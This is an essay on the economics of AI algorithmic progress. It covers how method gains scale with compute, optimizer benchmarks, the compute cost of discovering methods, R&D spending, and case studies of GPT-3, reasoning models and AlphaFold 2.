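Economists who model AI progress usually assume that better methods multiply the value of compute by the same factor at every scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider the results on LSTMs and Transformers conclusive evidence against this, which seems generous for experiments with models of under 30 million parameters. They describe an extreme alternative, with A for the quality of methods and T for training compute:

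capability = min(A, T) × T

This model is the strictest version of the idea that some methods only help once hardware improves. In the model, once A exceeds T, better methods add nothing until compute increases enough, so a field with fixed compute would stop improving however clever its researchers were.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a different explanation for the pattern. Laboratories may have found methods that favour large scale because they were scaling up. Budgets grew several-fold every year, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that would work on the next, larger machine and to drop those that helped only small models. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have looked for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Economists call innovation steered by such incentives "directed technical change". On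 this view, the growing gains reflect what researchers were looking for and may be poor evidence of which methods are possible.

They ask why nobody already has the right design for a superintelligent system and lacks only the computer to run it. They answer that researchers have no incentive to look for a design they could not use, and no way to confirm that they had found it. This is probably true in general, though deep learning has exceptions. In 1991, Schmidhuber's group published methods that it could test only on toy problems, and some later became useful. But such cases are easy to pick out afterwards, and people tend to forget the untested ideas that would have failed.

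One figure in the same paper supports the directed-research explanation. Better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year for a fixed target. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the earlier experiments as showing gains of 1.5-fold a year at small scale, which would come to only 17-fold over seven years. The figures are not strictly comparable, because even the smallest GPT-2 was far larger than the models in those experiments, and training time also falls when engineers write faster software. Still, contributors to a public contest have kept working on training NanoGPT, a small open version of GPT-2, and progress on a fixed target has been fast.

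If this explanation is correct, compute affects which methods a group finds before it affects which ones the group can use. Developers with similar amounts of compute would explore similar methods and so be more likely to make the same discoveries. A developer with a tenth of the compute would explore different methods and might find some that suit it better than anything the leading developers publish.

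### Optimizers whose advantage seemed to shrink

The gain can also fall as compute grows. In the formula, this happens if α is larger than α′, which means the old method improves faster. New optimizers seemed to be an example. An optimizer is the procedure that uses the error signal to change the parameters, and AdamW has long been the standard one for language models. AdamW scales the step for each parameter separately, whereas newer optimizers such as Muon and SOAP treat a layer's parameters as a matrix and adjust them jointly. The inventors of these newer optimizers often claimed that they made training up to twice as fast.

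In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no change helped, and extrapolated the settings for the largest models from smaller ones. They found that many of the earlier claims rested on a badly tuned AdamW. Correcting only the learning rate in an AdamW recipe that many papers had copied from GPT-3 made training a 100-million-parameter model about twice as fast.

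Compared with a well-tuned AdamW, the best new optimizers reduced the training needed by a factor of 1.4 at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, their lower loss no longer led to better average scores on a set of reading and reasoning tests. Curves fitted to the results predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. However, the advantage of several of these optimizers grew when a model of a given size trained on more text, so the effect of scale depended on whether the model or the data grew.

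A few months later, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that the decline came from the settings. The learning rate and the weight decay, a steady pull on the parameters towards zero, need to change as a network's layers get wider, and the right rule differs between optimizers. With rules derived for each optimizer, Muon, SOAP and a related method called Shampoo kept an advantage of about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly disappeared when the small model's settings were left unchanged. Giving Muon a rule that works well for AdamW cut its advantage at 1.4 billion parameters to less than 1.1.

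*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), from the group that ran the original comparison, associates the shrinking gains with the standard practice of constant weight decay. When the group instead held the overall size of each weight matrix and each update fixed, Muon trained 20 to 30 per cent faster at sizes up to 1.2 billion parameters. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had already used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. This was not a controlled comparison, but it makes the predicted reversal at 7 billion parameters look doubtful.

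So the best-known example of a shrinking advantage may be largely an effect of tuning. The same could be true of some growing gaps, including the LSTM's growing disadvantage. Small errors in the loss also produce large errors in comparisons of compute. Qiu and colleagues point out that with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2 per cent change in loss corresponds to a 40 per cent change in estimated compute, which is as large as the advantage they were trying to measure.

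A developer can therefore have enough compute for a method and still reject it because they carried over the wrong learning rate. Step 3 of the argument, that any competent group can make a method work above some level of compute, holds only if "competent" includes knowing how to retune the method at each scale. A laboratory can keep that know-how to itself.

### When researchers could have tested the Transformer

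The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to grow with compute, but curves fitted to the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it would already have been large at budgets available in 2012, five years before the Transformer was introduced. Training AlexNet that year took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, more than any run in those experiments. With less than a twentieth of that compute, a Transformer could have matched an LSTM language model trained with all of it. Two gaming cards running for a week would have been enough to show a large difference.

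There is also little sign of an earlier period when the Transformer would have looked useless. Extended to smaller amounts of compute, the two curves cross at around 10^13 FLOP, where either model has learned very little about language. The exact point means little because the extrapolation is so long, but a serious language model in 2012 would have used far more compute than that.

In 2012, the Transformer's design and several of its parts did not yet exist. Even the Retro Transformer uses a version of the Adam optimizer (2014), residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer (2015 in their familiar form), and layer normalisation (2016). Finding a design also takes far more resources than testing a finished one. The Transformer was testable about as soon as anyone conceived it, and probably would have been testable five years earlier. The growth in its advantage helps explain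 why developers came to depend on it, but not why it appeared in 2017.

A smooth power law also has no threshold. If the gain grows as C^0.28, compute has to rise about twelvefold to double the gain. A developer with half its rival's compute gets a gain only 18 per cent smaller, and one with a tenth gets about half the gain. Any of these developers that knows about the method has good reason to use it. The "level" in step 3 is then the point at which the saving justifies the trouble of switching, and moderate differences in budget barely affect whether a developer has reached it.

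Compute budgets matter more for a method that starts out worse than its competitor, as the Vision Transformer did on small datasets. In the earlier example with a break-even point at 10^18 FLOP, a developer working at 3 × 10^17 FLOP would measure a gain of about 0.74, and one working at 3 × 10^18 FLOP would measure about 1.3. They would draw opposite conclusions, but a poorly chosen learning rate could easily produce either result.

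It is more reliable to train both methods at several sizes and compare the slopes. Runs at 10^14, 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP would show gains of 0.1, 0.18 and 0.32. On logarithmic axes, these lie on a straight line that reaches 1 at 10^18. Long before it has the compute to use the method at that scale, a laboratory that does this can expect the method to become worthwhile and prepare in secret, while a rival that tests at only one size will see the method lose.

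## How much compute it takes to discover a method

Developers use compute on a new method at three stages. First, someone gets a version to work in a small test. Next, someone shows that the benefit holds at larger sizes. Finally, a developer that wants to profit from the method trains a frontier model with it.

Inventing a method can take far less compute than exploiting it. All the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer ran on one machine with eight GPUs and used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). OpenAI used about 8,000 times as much to train GPT-3. Compute therefore limited who could exploit the Transformer in 2020, but this isn't evidence that it limited who could have invented it in 2017. Compute can trigger the discovery of a method only if proposing the method or showing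 that it holds at scale takes a lot of compute.

### What 36 published methods cost

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 methods used to pretrain two open-weight models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the main phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. For each method, he estimated the training compute of every model in the original paper, including those trained only to test one component, and added the results. He also estimated hardware capacity, the combined speed of the researchers' chips, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, reaches about 1,000 TFLOP/s.

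| Method | Year | Compute (FLOP) | Hardware (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens | 2015 | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| ZeRO, which divides the memory needed for training among many chips | 2019 | negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | unknown |
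| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.85 × 10^23 | unknown |

The experiments on multi-token prediction used more compute than GPT-3's training run.

Nine of the 36 methods took a negligible number of operations to discover. Most of these perform the same mathematics faster or in less memory, so researchers can check them in a few training steps without training a whole model. To run those steps, though, researchers used the equivalent of at least 16 H100s for five of the nine methods, and about 480 for one way of splitting a model across a cluster.

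Among the other methods, compute per paper grew 2.53-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), while hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold. Performance per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers' spending must also have roughly doubled each year. Compute budgets for final training runs grew about fourfold a year, according to the figure that Gundlach and colleagues used. Testing a method therefore took more compute over time, but less relative to a final training run.

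Barnett then calculated how many of the methods a legal limit on compute would have ruled out. A cap at GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half, as would a cap at eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

The average hides a strong trend. GPT-2's training took roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and sorting his list by date gives this:

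| Date of the method | Number of methods | Within 2 × 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2020 | 11 | 9 |
| 2021–2023 | 17 | 12 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

The median for the eight methods of 2024 is about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than a third of GPT-3's training compute.

The figure for eight H100s is less certain because Barnett could estimate hardware for only 23 methods, 13 of which fit within that limit. Another 13 methods have no hardware estimate, and they include ten of the twelve that used more than 10^22 FLOP. Eight H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would have needed just over a year for the Chinchilla experiments, so a group with only that hardware could have run them, but a better-equipped group would probably have finished first.

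Researchers may also have used far more compute than they needed. Well-equipped groups have little reason to economise, and Barnett expects that under a compute cap they would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier. Gundlach and colleagues needed only much smaller runs to show the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, though they already had the finished design. All the experiments in the 2017 Transformer paper would have taken about six weeks on twenty of the gaming cards used for AlexNet, if the cards had had enough memory.

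### What the published figures leave out

Papers report the experiments that worked. If a group tries ten ideas that fail for each one that succeeds, and tests them all equally thoroughly, the discovery really costs eleven times the published figure. Barnett therefore calls his numbers a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. (They are not a lower bound on what the discovery required, because the same people could have been more frugal.)

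He also mostly counts only the paper that introduced a method, although later groups are often the ones who show that it works at scale. One exception on his list is DeepSeek's 2024 validation of fill-in-the-middle training, in which a model learns to complete a gap in a text. Researchers at OpenAI had used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP to test the method in 2022, and DeepSeek's validation took another 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Some of that may have gone into a model that DeepSeek wanted to release anyway, but the follow-up clearly still took a lot of compute, even though the method had already been published.

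The list omits closed laboratories, which run the largest experiments, and methods for post-training, the later phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant or teaches it to reason. Barnett notes that post-training has usually taken much less compute than pretraining, so its methods may have taken less compute to discover, but that this may change as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. The list also favours the two companies' own work, since developers tend to cite themselves. Five of the 17 methods he traced for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek.

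### Experiments and final runs

Company accounts include spending on failed attempts, which papers leave out. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, used press reports to break down OpenAI's 2024 spending on compute. The reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models for users, and $1 billion for research. The research figure is an accounting charge that spreads the actual cost over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which puts research spending at $2 billion and total research and development (R&D) spending, including training, at $5 billion.

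It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, for example, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. It put the cost of all the final runs at about $480 million, or 9.6 per cent of the R&D total. Changing the guess about research costs changes this share only a little, from 12 per cent if OpenAI spent $1 billion on research to 8 per cent if it spent $3 billion. The underlying documents are a bigger weakness, because OpenAI prepared them for investors in September 2024 and had to project the last quarter.

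Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared this spending with estimates for the models each had released.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
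|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2 per cent, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the experiments used to develop them.

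These percentages are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so they account for a smaller share of the operations than of the spending. If OpenAI's other R&D work used its chips half as efficiently as the final runs did, the final runs would account for about 18 per cent of the FLOP. Some of the remaining money also went on work other than trying out methods. Denain and Wu mention generating synthetic training data and training models that companies never release.

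More recent figures for Anthropic are even less specific. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and its own use of Claude. It doesn't separate experiments from final runs.

A large experiment budget shows that developers think experiments are worth the money, but not that any particular discovery depended on those experiments. A company with plenty of chips will also test its less promising ideas, and many experiments serve only to choose the settings and data for the company's next model.

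The Chinese figures are more telling than OpenAI's, because developers behind the frontier can copy the leaders' methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so learning from the leaders has not removed the need for experiments. This fits DeepSeek's experience with fill-in-the-middle training. Developers who adopt a published method still need compute to test whether it works with their own data, chips and model design.

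The same essay argues that developers with the most compute also invent more, since the modern Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. It concedes in a footnote that coming up with these ideas may not have needed much compute, but calls it "still telling" that the compute-rich laboratories were the ones to do it. The essay also says that those laboratories probably employ the best researchers, so it is hard to tell whether compute or talent explains their record. The original Transformer was trained on a single machine with eight chips, which suggests that coming up with it did not need much compute.

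### Whether researchers can substitute for compute

A developer that is short of compute may be able to make up for it by hiring more people to design better experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers can substitute for compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips, but the answer also matters for competition between laboratories with human researchers.

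They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how readily one input can replace another. Compute and researchers are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case more of one is of limited use without more of the other. If σ is zero, they work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses.

Nobody can observe σ directly, but companies reveal it by how they respond to prices. Write K for research compute, H for the number of staff, w for the average wage and r for the price of compute. A company that keeps its costs as low as possible will choose

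ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

If wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises by a factor of 2^σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation to 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024 and found σ = 2.58, which makes the factor about six. At that value, compute and researchers would be strong substitutes. If both inputs had equal weight, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's research compute could match the rival's research effort with about two and a half times the staff.

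Their other specification assumes that research depends on the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more compute:

number of experiments = x × research compute / training compute

Here x is a bonus for extrapolation. If a run at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, x is 1,000. With M for training compute, the equation to fit becomes

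ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln(M) + constant

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so experiments and researchers would be almost perfect complements. Hiring more researchers would add nothing unless the laboratory also ran more experiments.

The same facts can give both answers. Suppose that a company's wages double, the price of compute halves, and the size of its training runs and its research compute per employee both grow tenfold. Labour has become four times as expensive relative to compute, and the company has responded by using ten times as much compute per employee. That gives σ = ln 10 / ln 4, or about 1.7, so labour and compute look like substitutes. But a full-size experiment now needs ten times the compute at half the price, so it costs five times as much, while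 wages have only doubled. The company still runs as many experiments per employee as before, even though experiments have become more expensive relative to labour, which gives σ = 0.

The choice therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the final model, and the data are too weak to settle it. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. They acknowledge that this assumes the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so that equation actually measures whether staff numbers responded to prices at a given level of training compute, and its very close fit (an R² of 0.98) means little.

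The ratio may be far off. On the later estimate for OpenAI, everything other than final runs cost about nine times as much as the final runs. A constant error would change only the constant term, not σ, but a ratio that changed over the years would affect σ.

The finding that compute and researchers are substitutes is also less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest. Using only data from 2020 onwards reduces σ from 2.58 to 1.49, and calculating compute prices differently reduces it to 0.89, which is below 1 and so implies that they are complements. Whitfill and Wu nevertheless describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar. The estimate based on near-frontier experiments stayed between −0.77 and 0.13. In support of this estimate, they note that adding training compute to the first equation changed σ completely, though it should have had no effect if that equation had been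 right. However, the first equation uses somewhat better data. A later paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), cites them for the possibility that experiment compute is a strong complement to researchers, which is fair as long as this is treated only as a possibility.

Even if the complements result is right, a smaller laboratory would not necessarily discover less, because the formula divides a company's research compute by its own training compute. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's research and training compute can run as many experiments near the size of its own models as the leader can near the size of its models. The smaller laboratory is at a disadvantage when it wants to know what works at the leader's size, where it depends on x, its skill at extrapolating from small runs.

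### The stage that depends on compute

Many important methods seem to have taken little compute to propose. Academic groups, which seldom have the largest computers, contributed seven of the 36 methods in Barnett's list, including AdamW, byte-pair encoding and FlashAttention. Showing that a method holds at scale has been much more closely linked to compute, at least since about 2022, and every developer seems to have to repeat part of that work itself.

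The cost of one such test is still moderate for a company. If past trends continue, Barnett expects the median new method in 2028 to take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used for frontier models in 2025. Those chips would finish in about a month at 40 per cent of top speed and cost $1.4 million at $2 an hour each. MiniMax's $141 million could have paid for about 100 such tests in a year, and OpenAI's $5 billion for about 3,600. Both could afford to test any given idea, but OpenAI could test far more ideas that failed before it found one that worked.

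## Whether rivals arrive together because of compute or shared knowledge

Rival developers often release similar models within a few months of each other. Equal access to compute or shared knowledge could cause this. Release dates would look much the same in either case, so to tell the causes apart we need to know what else we would expect to see under each.

### Four causes of near-simultaneous results

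If compute explains why rivals arrive together, a developer gets a method working soon after it has enough compute, whether or not it knows about anyone else's work. Poorer developers arrive later, by roughly the extra time they take to obtain that compute.

Rivals also share papers, open-source software and staff. This should make their methods similar in detail, including arbitrary choices that a group working alone would probably make differently. Their methods should then diverge when they stop publishing, even if they all buy the same chips.

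A demonstration can have a large effect even if rivals learn from it only that the effort is worthwhile, and nothing about the method. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect. Roger Bannister became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy did it 46 days later. Landy had already run several miles in about 4:02, so he might have managed it anyway, and AI developers might likewise have succeeded without a rival's demonstration. If demonstrations cause rivals to arrive together, there should be little activity beforehand and a burst of similar results afterwards, delayed by about as long as the work takes.

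Results can also coincide because rivals work to the same calendar. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils, sets six new problems each July. In 2025 the pupils sat the papers on 15 and 16 July. OpenAI announced on 19 July that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score on 21 July. The olympiad's coordinators graded and confirmed Google DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's work.

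The two days between these announcements are almost useless for measuring how far one developer was ahead of the other. Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard in July 2024, so the two developers could have passed gold standard many months apart and still announced it in the same week. They could have tested their models on older problems, but the training data might have included the published solutions. Likewise, nobody could claim a result on the 2026 problems until that year's contest, held in Shanghai in July.

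The effect of a demonstration matters most for secrecy, as a variation on the lead-time formula shows. Suppose that leader A reaches a capability and waits h months before showing it. Rival B already has the compute but starts work only when it sees A's result, and then needs r months. In that case

lead time = h + r

A's lead no longer depends on when B acquired its compute. Each month that A stays silent adds a month to the lead, until B would have started on its own.

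### GPT-3 and the models that followed

GPT-3 is the best-documented test of these explanations. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier traced how other developers came to have similar models. He wrote case studies of nine language models, including GPT-3, and consulted about 30 experts, roughly 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it was trained to predict text with at least 10^23 FLOP and used all its parameters for every token.

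DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Meta took 23 months to release OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3 with about 2 per cent lower accuracy on average. But the date of a paper is a poor starting point for measuring a lead. Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 seven months before the paper came out. If so, DeepMind finished training Gopher about 14 months after OpenAI finished training GPT-3. The papers came out about 18 months apart, because DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021.

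Compute was the main obstacle for most groups trying to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent $12 million on GPT-3's final training run (90 per cent interval $5–33 million) and $49 million on compute including experiments. Meta spent less two years later, about $1.7 million on the final run for OPT-175B and $6 million in total, partly because its newer chips were up to six times as efficient. On a typical project, compute cost 16 times as much as salaries (interval 3–81 times). Cottier is 85 per cent confident that no university, very small company or government laboratory publicly developed a GPT-3-like model in the first two years without a well-funded company as a partner. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to copy GPT-3 but could not get enough chips.

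A group with more know-how could replicate GPT-3 with less money. Cottier thinks that with a total compute budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven laboratories had the skill and hardware to do it. With about $10 million, a group could afford more failed attempts and less efficient training, so it would need only about four people with a combined two years' experience of training large models.

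Google and DeepMind, which were separate laboratories under the same parent company, had the chips, engineers and data. According to Cottier, they lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 would be so useful and that the benefits of scaling were so predictable. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that laboratories like Google clearly had the resources to reach GPT-3's scale before OpenAI did, but that she did not know whether it would have been a priority. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind, the Gopher paper's last author, said that colleagues had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

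The published literature does not seem to have been enough to persuade rivals to train a model as large as GPT-3. Kaplan's group at OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper. Anyone who had trained a model the size of GPT-2 could have used these laws to predict that a much larger one would have a lower loss, yet nobody else announced a model on GPT-3's scale in those four months. That was a short time to act, however. Meta later took 78 days to go from the start of the OPT project to a trained model, and four more months to publish.

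Even the GPT-3 paper attracted little attention at first. Google searches for the model stayed at 1 or 2 per cent of their later peak for about six weeks, then shot up in July, when early users began posting working code that GPT-3 had written. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up later models, ahead of donated compute and open-source training software. This fits the demonstration explanation better than the shared-literature one, since the paper had been public the whole time.

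Cottier does not think that multiple discovery contributed significantly to the spread of these models. He estimates that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling laws, a rival would have needed six months to discover one or the other, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 18 months. It is not obvious when the six months should start, but Cottier bases the figure on how much he thinks GPT-3's release sped up Google and DeepMind. It therefore makes more sense to add them to the date DeepMind actually had Gopher, December 2020, which would move the model to mid-2021. Counting from May 2020 instead would put the discovery in November, a month before DeepMind had Gopher, and would imply that publication hardly mattered.

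The figure rests on rather thin evidence. Cottier first asked how much earlier GPT-3 had arrived than people would have expected, and combined three answers:

| Basis for the expected date | Months after May 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | 25 | 30% |
| Same trend, allowing for models that used ten times the average | 2 | 50% |
| One researcher's remark that GPT-3 moved others forward by about a year | 12 | 20% |

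The weighted average is 11 months, but Cottier lowered it to six by judgement, partly because Turc had not found GPT-3's scale surprising. The averaged estimates, 2 and 25 months, differ widely, and he warns that many of his conclusions rest on intuition and a few cases from one field.

These findings also give some support to the compute explanation. Compute largely determined who could build such a model. DeepMind was already working in the same direction, and Cottier expects that a rival would have succeeded within months even without the papers. The older theory of multiple discovery would predict roughly this when several strong groups are close to solving a problem.

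The delay at Google and DeepMind is evidence against compute as the trigger, and it fits Branwen's account of OpenAI's bet on scaling. Six months is also a long time commercially. Added to the 14-month gap between the trained models, it would give OpenAI a lead of about 20 months if it published nothing, or 15 to 32 months within Cottier's interval. Cottier thinks OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months sooner and DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months sooner, and that both delays probably slowed other developers significantly.

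Compute seems to explain why most groups were absent, while conviction explains the order in which the few with enough compute arrived. The six-step argument works only if compute explains both.

### Reasoning models after o1

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought, its intermediate working, before it answers. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, on 12 September 2024 and released an early version the same day. Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5.

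The announcement, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), revealed the general approach, which was to use large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought. Two charts showed that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, both when OpenAI trained the model for longer and when the model spent longer on each question. On the AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for school pupils, o1 solved 74 per cent of the 2024 problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

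OpenAI did not explain the algorithm, rewards or training problems behind o1. It showed users only a summary of each chain of thought, citing "competitive advantage", user experience and the wish to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning. Without these details, outside researchers debated at least four explanations of how o1 worked, some involving an explicit search through possible solutions.

Rivals had plenty of information besides the announcement. Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, describes o1 as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" trick, which researchers published in May 2022. *o1* (2024), a report on the website LifeArchitect, points to a paper that Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, released a month before o1. The paper found that on problems a small model can sometimes solve, extra computation while answering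 could make it outperform a model 14 times larger. Sequoia Capital's podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* calls the combination of language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning "a holy grail for many leading AI labs". The press had also been reporting on OpenAI's project since November 2023.

DeepSeek had a suitable algorithm of its own before o1 came out. It had published group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in early 2024, in work on mathematical reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they applied it to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large model trained only to predict text. For each question, the model writes 16 answers. A program rewards answers that are correct, by comparing them with a known solution or running tests on the code, and gives a further reward for following the required format. GRPO then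 calculates each answer's advantage from its reward:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If four of the 16 answers are correct and the format reward is the same for all, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The older standard method needs a second large network, called a value model, to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO compares the answers with each other instead, so it doesn't need a value model.

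DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, without showing it worked solutions beforehand. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 training steps, and its answers grew longer as it began to check its work and try alternatives. But its working was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek started by training the model on thousands of readable examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and further training on selected answers. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the same test.

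The method needs a good enough starting model, which supports the compute explanation. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they get the same reward for correctness, and the model learns nothing about how to solve it. If every question is equally hard, a model that succeeds 15.6 per cent of the time will get at least one correct answer in 93 per cent of its groups of 16, compared with fewer than 2 per cent for a model that succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning of this kind could therefore look hopeless with a weak model and work well with a stronger one. Guo and colleagues conclude that the ability was largely present in the pretrained model, and that bringing it out takes hard questions, a reliable way of checking answers and enough compute.

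Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) at Moonshot reached a similar recipe in *Kimi k1.5*. They also trained a model by reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, and they used no value model, tree search (which explores many branching continuations of an answer) or process reward model (which grades each step of the working). Like DeepSeek, they compared each answer's reward with the average for the same question. But Moonshot penalised answers that were longer than necessary, and it gave its model worked examples before reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did for R1 but not for R1-Zero.

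This looks like a multiple discovery at the level of method, since both groups chose a simpler design than many outsiders expected. But they were not working in isolation. Du and colleagues cite OpenAI's announcement for the idea of training chains of thought with reinforcement learning, and GRPO was already public. DeepSeek's model may also have learned from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues report that some web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers generated by those models, although DeepSeek says it did not include them intentionally. Such answers could pass on knowledge of mathematics and programming, but they could hardly pass on the raw reasoning that OpenAI had hidden.

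DeepSeek and Moonshot released their models on the same day, 20 January 2025. Chinese New Year may partly explain the shared date, because it fell on 29 January and companies often try to finish projects before the holiday. The two companies also reached these models through different earlier releases. DeepSeek released a preview of R1 in November 2024, while Moonshot, according to the news site LongPort, built up to its model with k0-math in November and k1 in December.

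Equal compute does not explain the order in which developers released reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth as much training compute as OpenAI used for o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Meta had far more chips than DeepSeek but released no comparable reasoning model in those months. A strong base model was probably necessary, but several developers already had one and did not produce a model like o1 before OpenAI did.

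The demonstration's contribution is harder to judge. DeepSeek's preview came 69 days after o1, so some of the work was almost certainly under way before o1 appeared. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If that is true, Anthropic must already have had most of what it needed. But it did not release a reasoning model until February 2025, five months after o1, so release dates put it behind DeepSeek and Moonshot even if it had the capability first. OpenAI had probably also finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its lead may have been longer than the public dates suggest.

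### An academic reproduction of AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 is DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It won CASP14, an international prediction contest, by a wide margin in late 2020. David Baker's group at the University of Washington came second, then set out to build a similar program before DeepMind had published the details.

DeepMind had revealed some of the design. According to Epoch AI, Baker's group knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention to compare the sequences of related proteins, that it predicted the structure in a single trained system, and that part of the network was built so that rotating a protein would rotate the predicted structure in the same way. They did not know the exact architecture, the loss functions or the training techniques. They built RoseTTAFold within about seven months. It scored 80.3 per cent on a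 measure of structural similarity, compared with 90.2 for AlphaFold 2, by Epoch AI's readings from a chart. The papers on both systems appeared on 15 July 2021.

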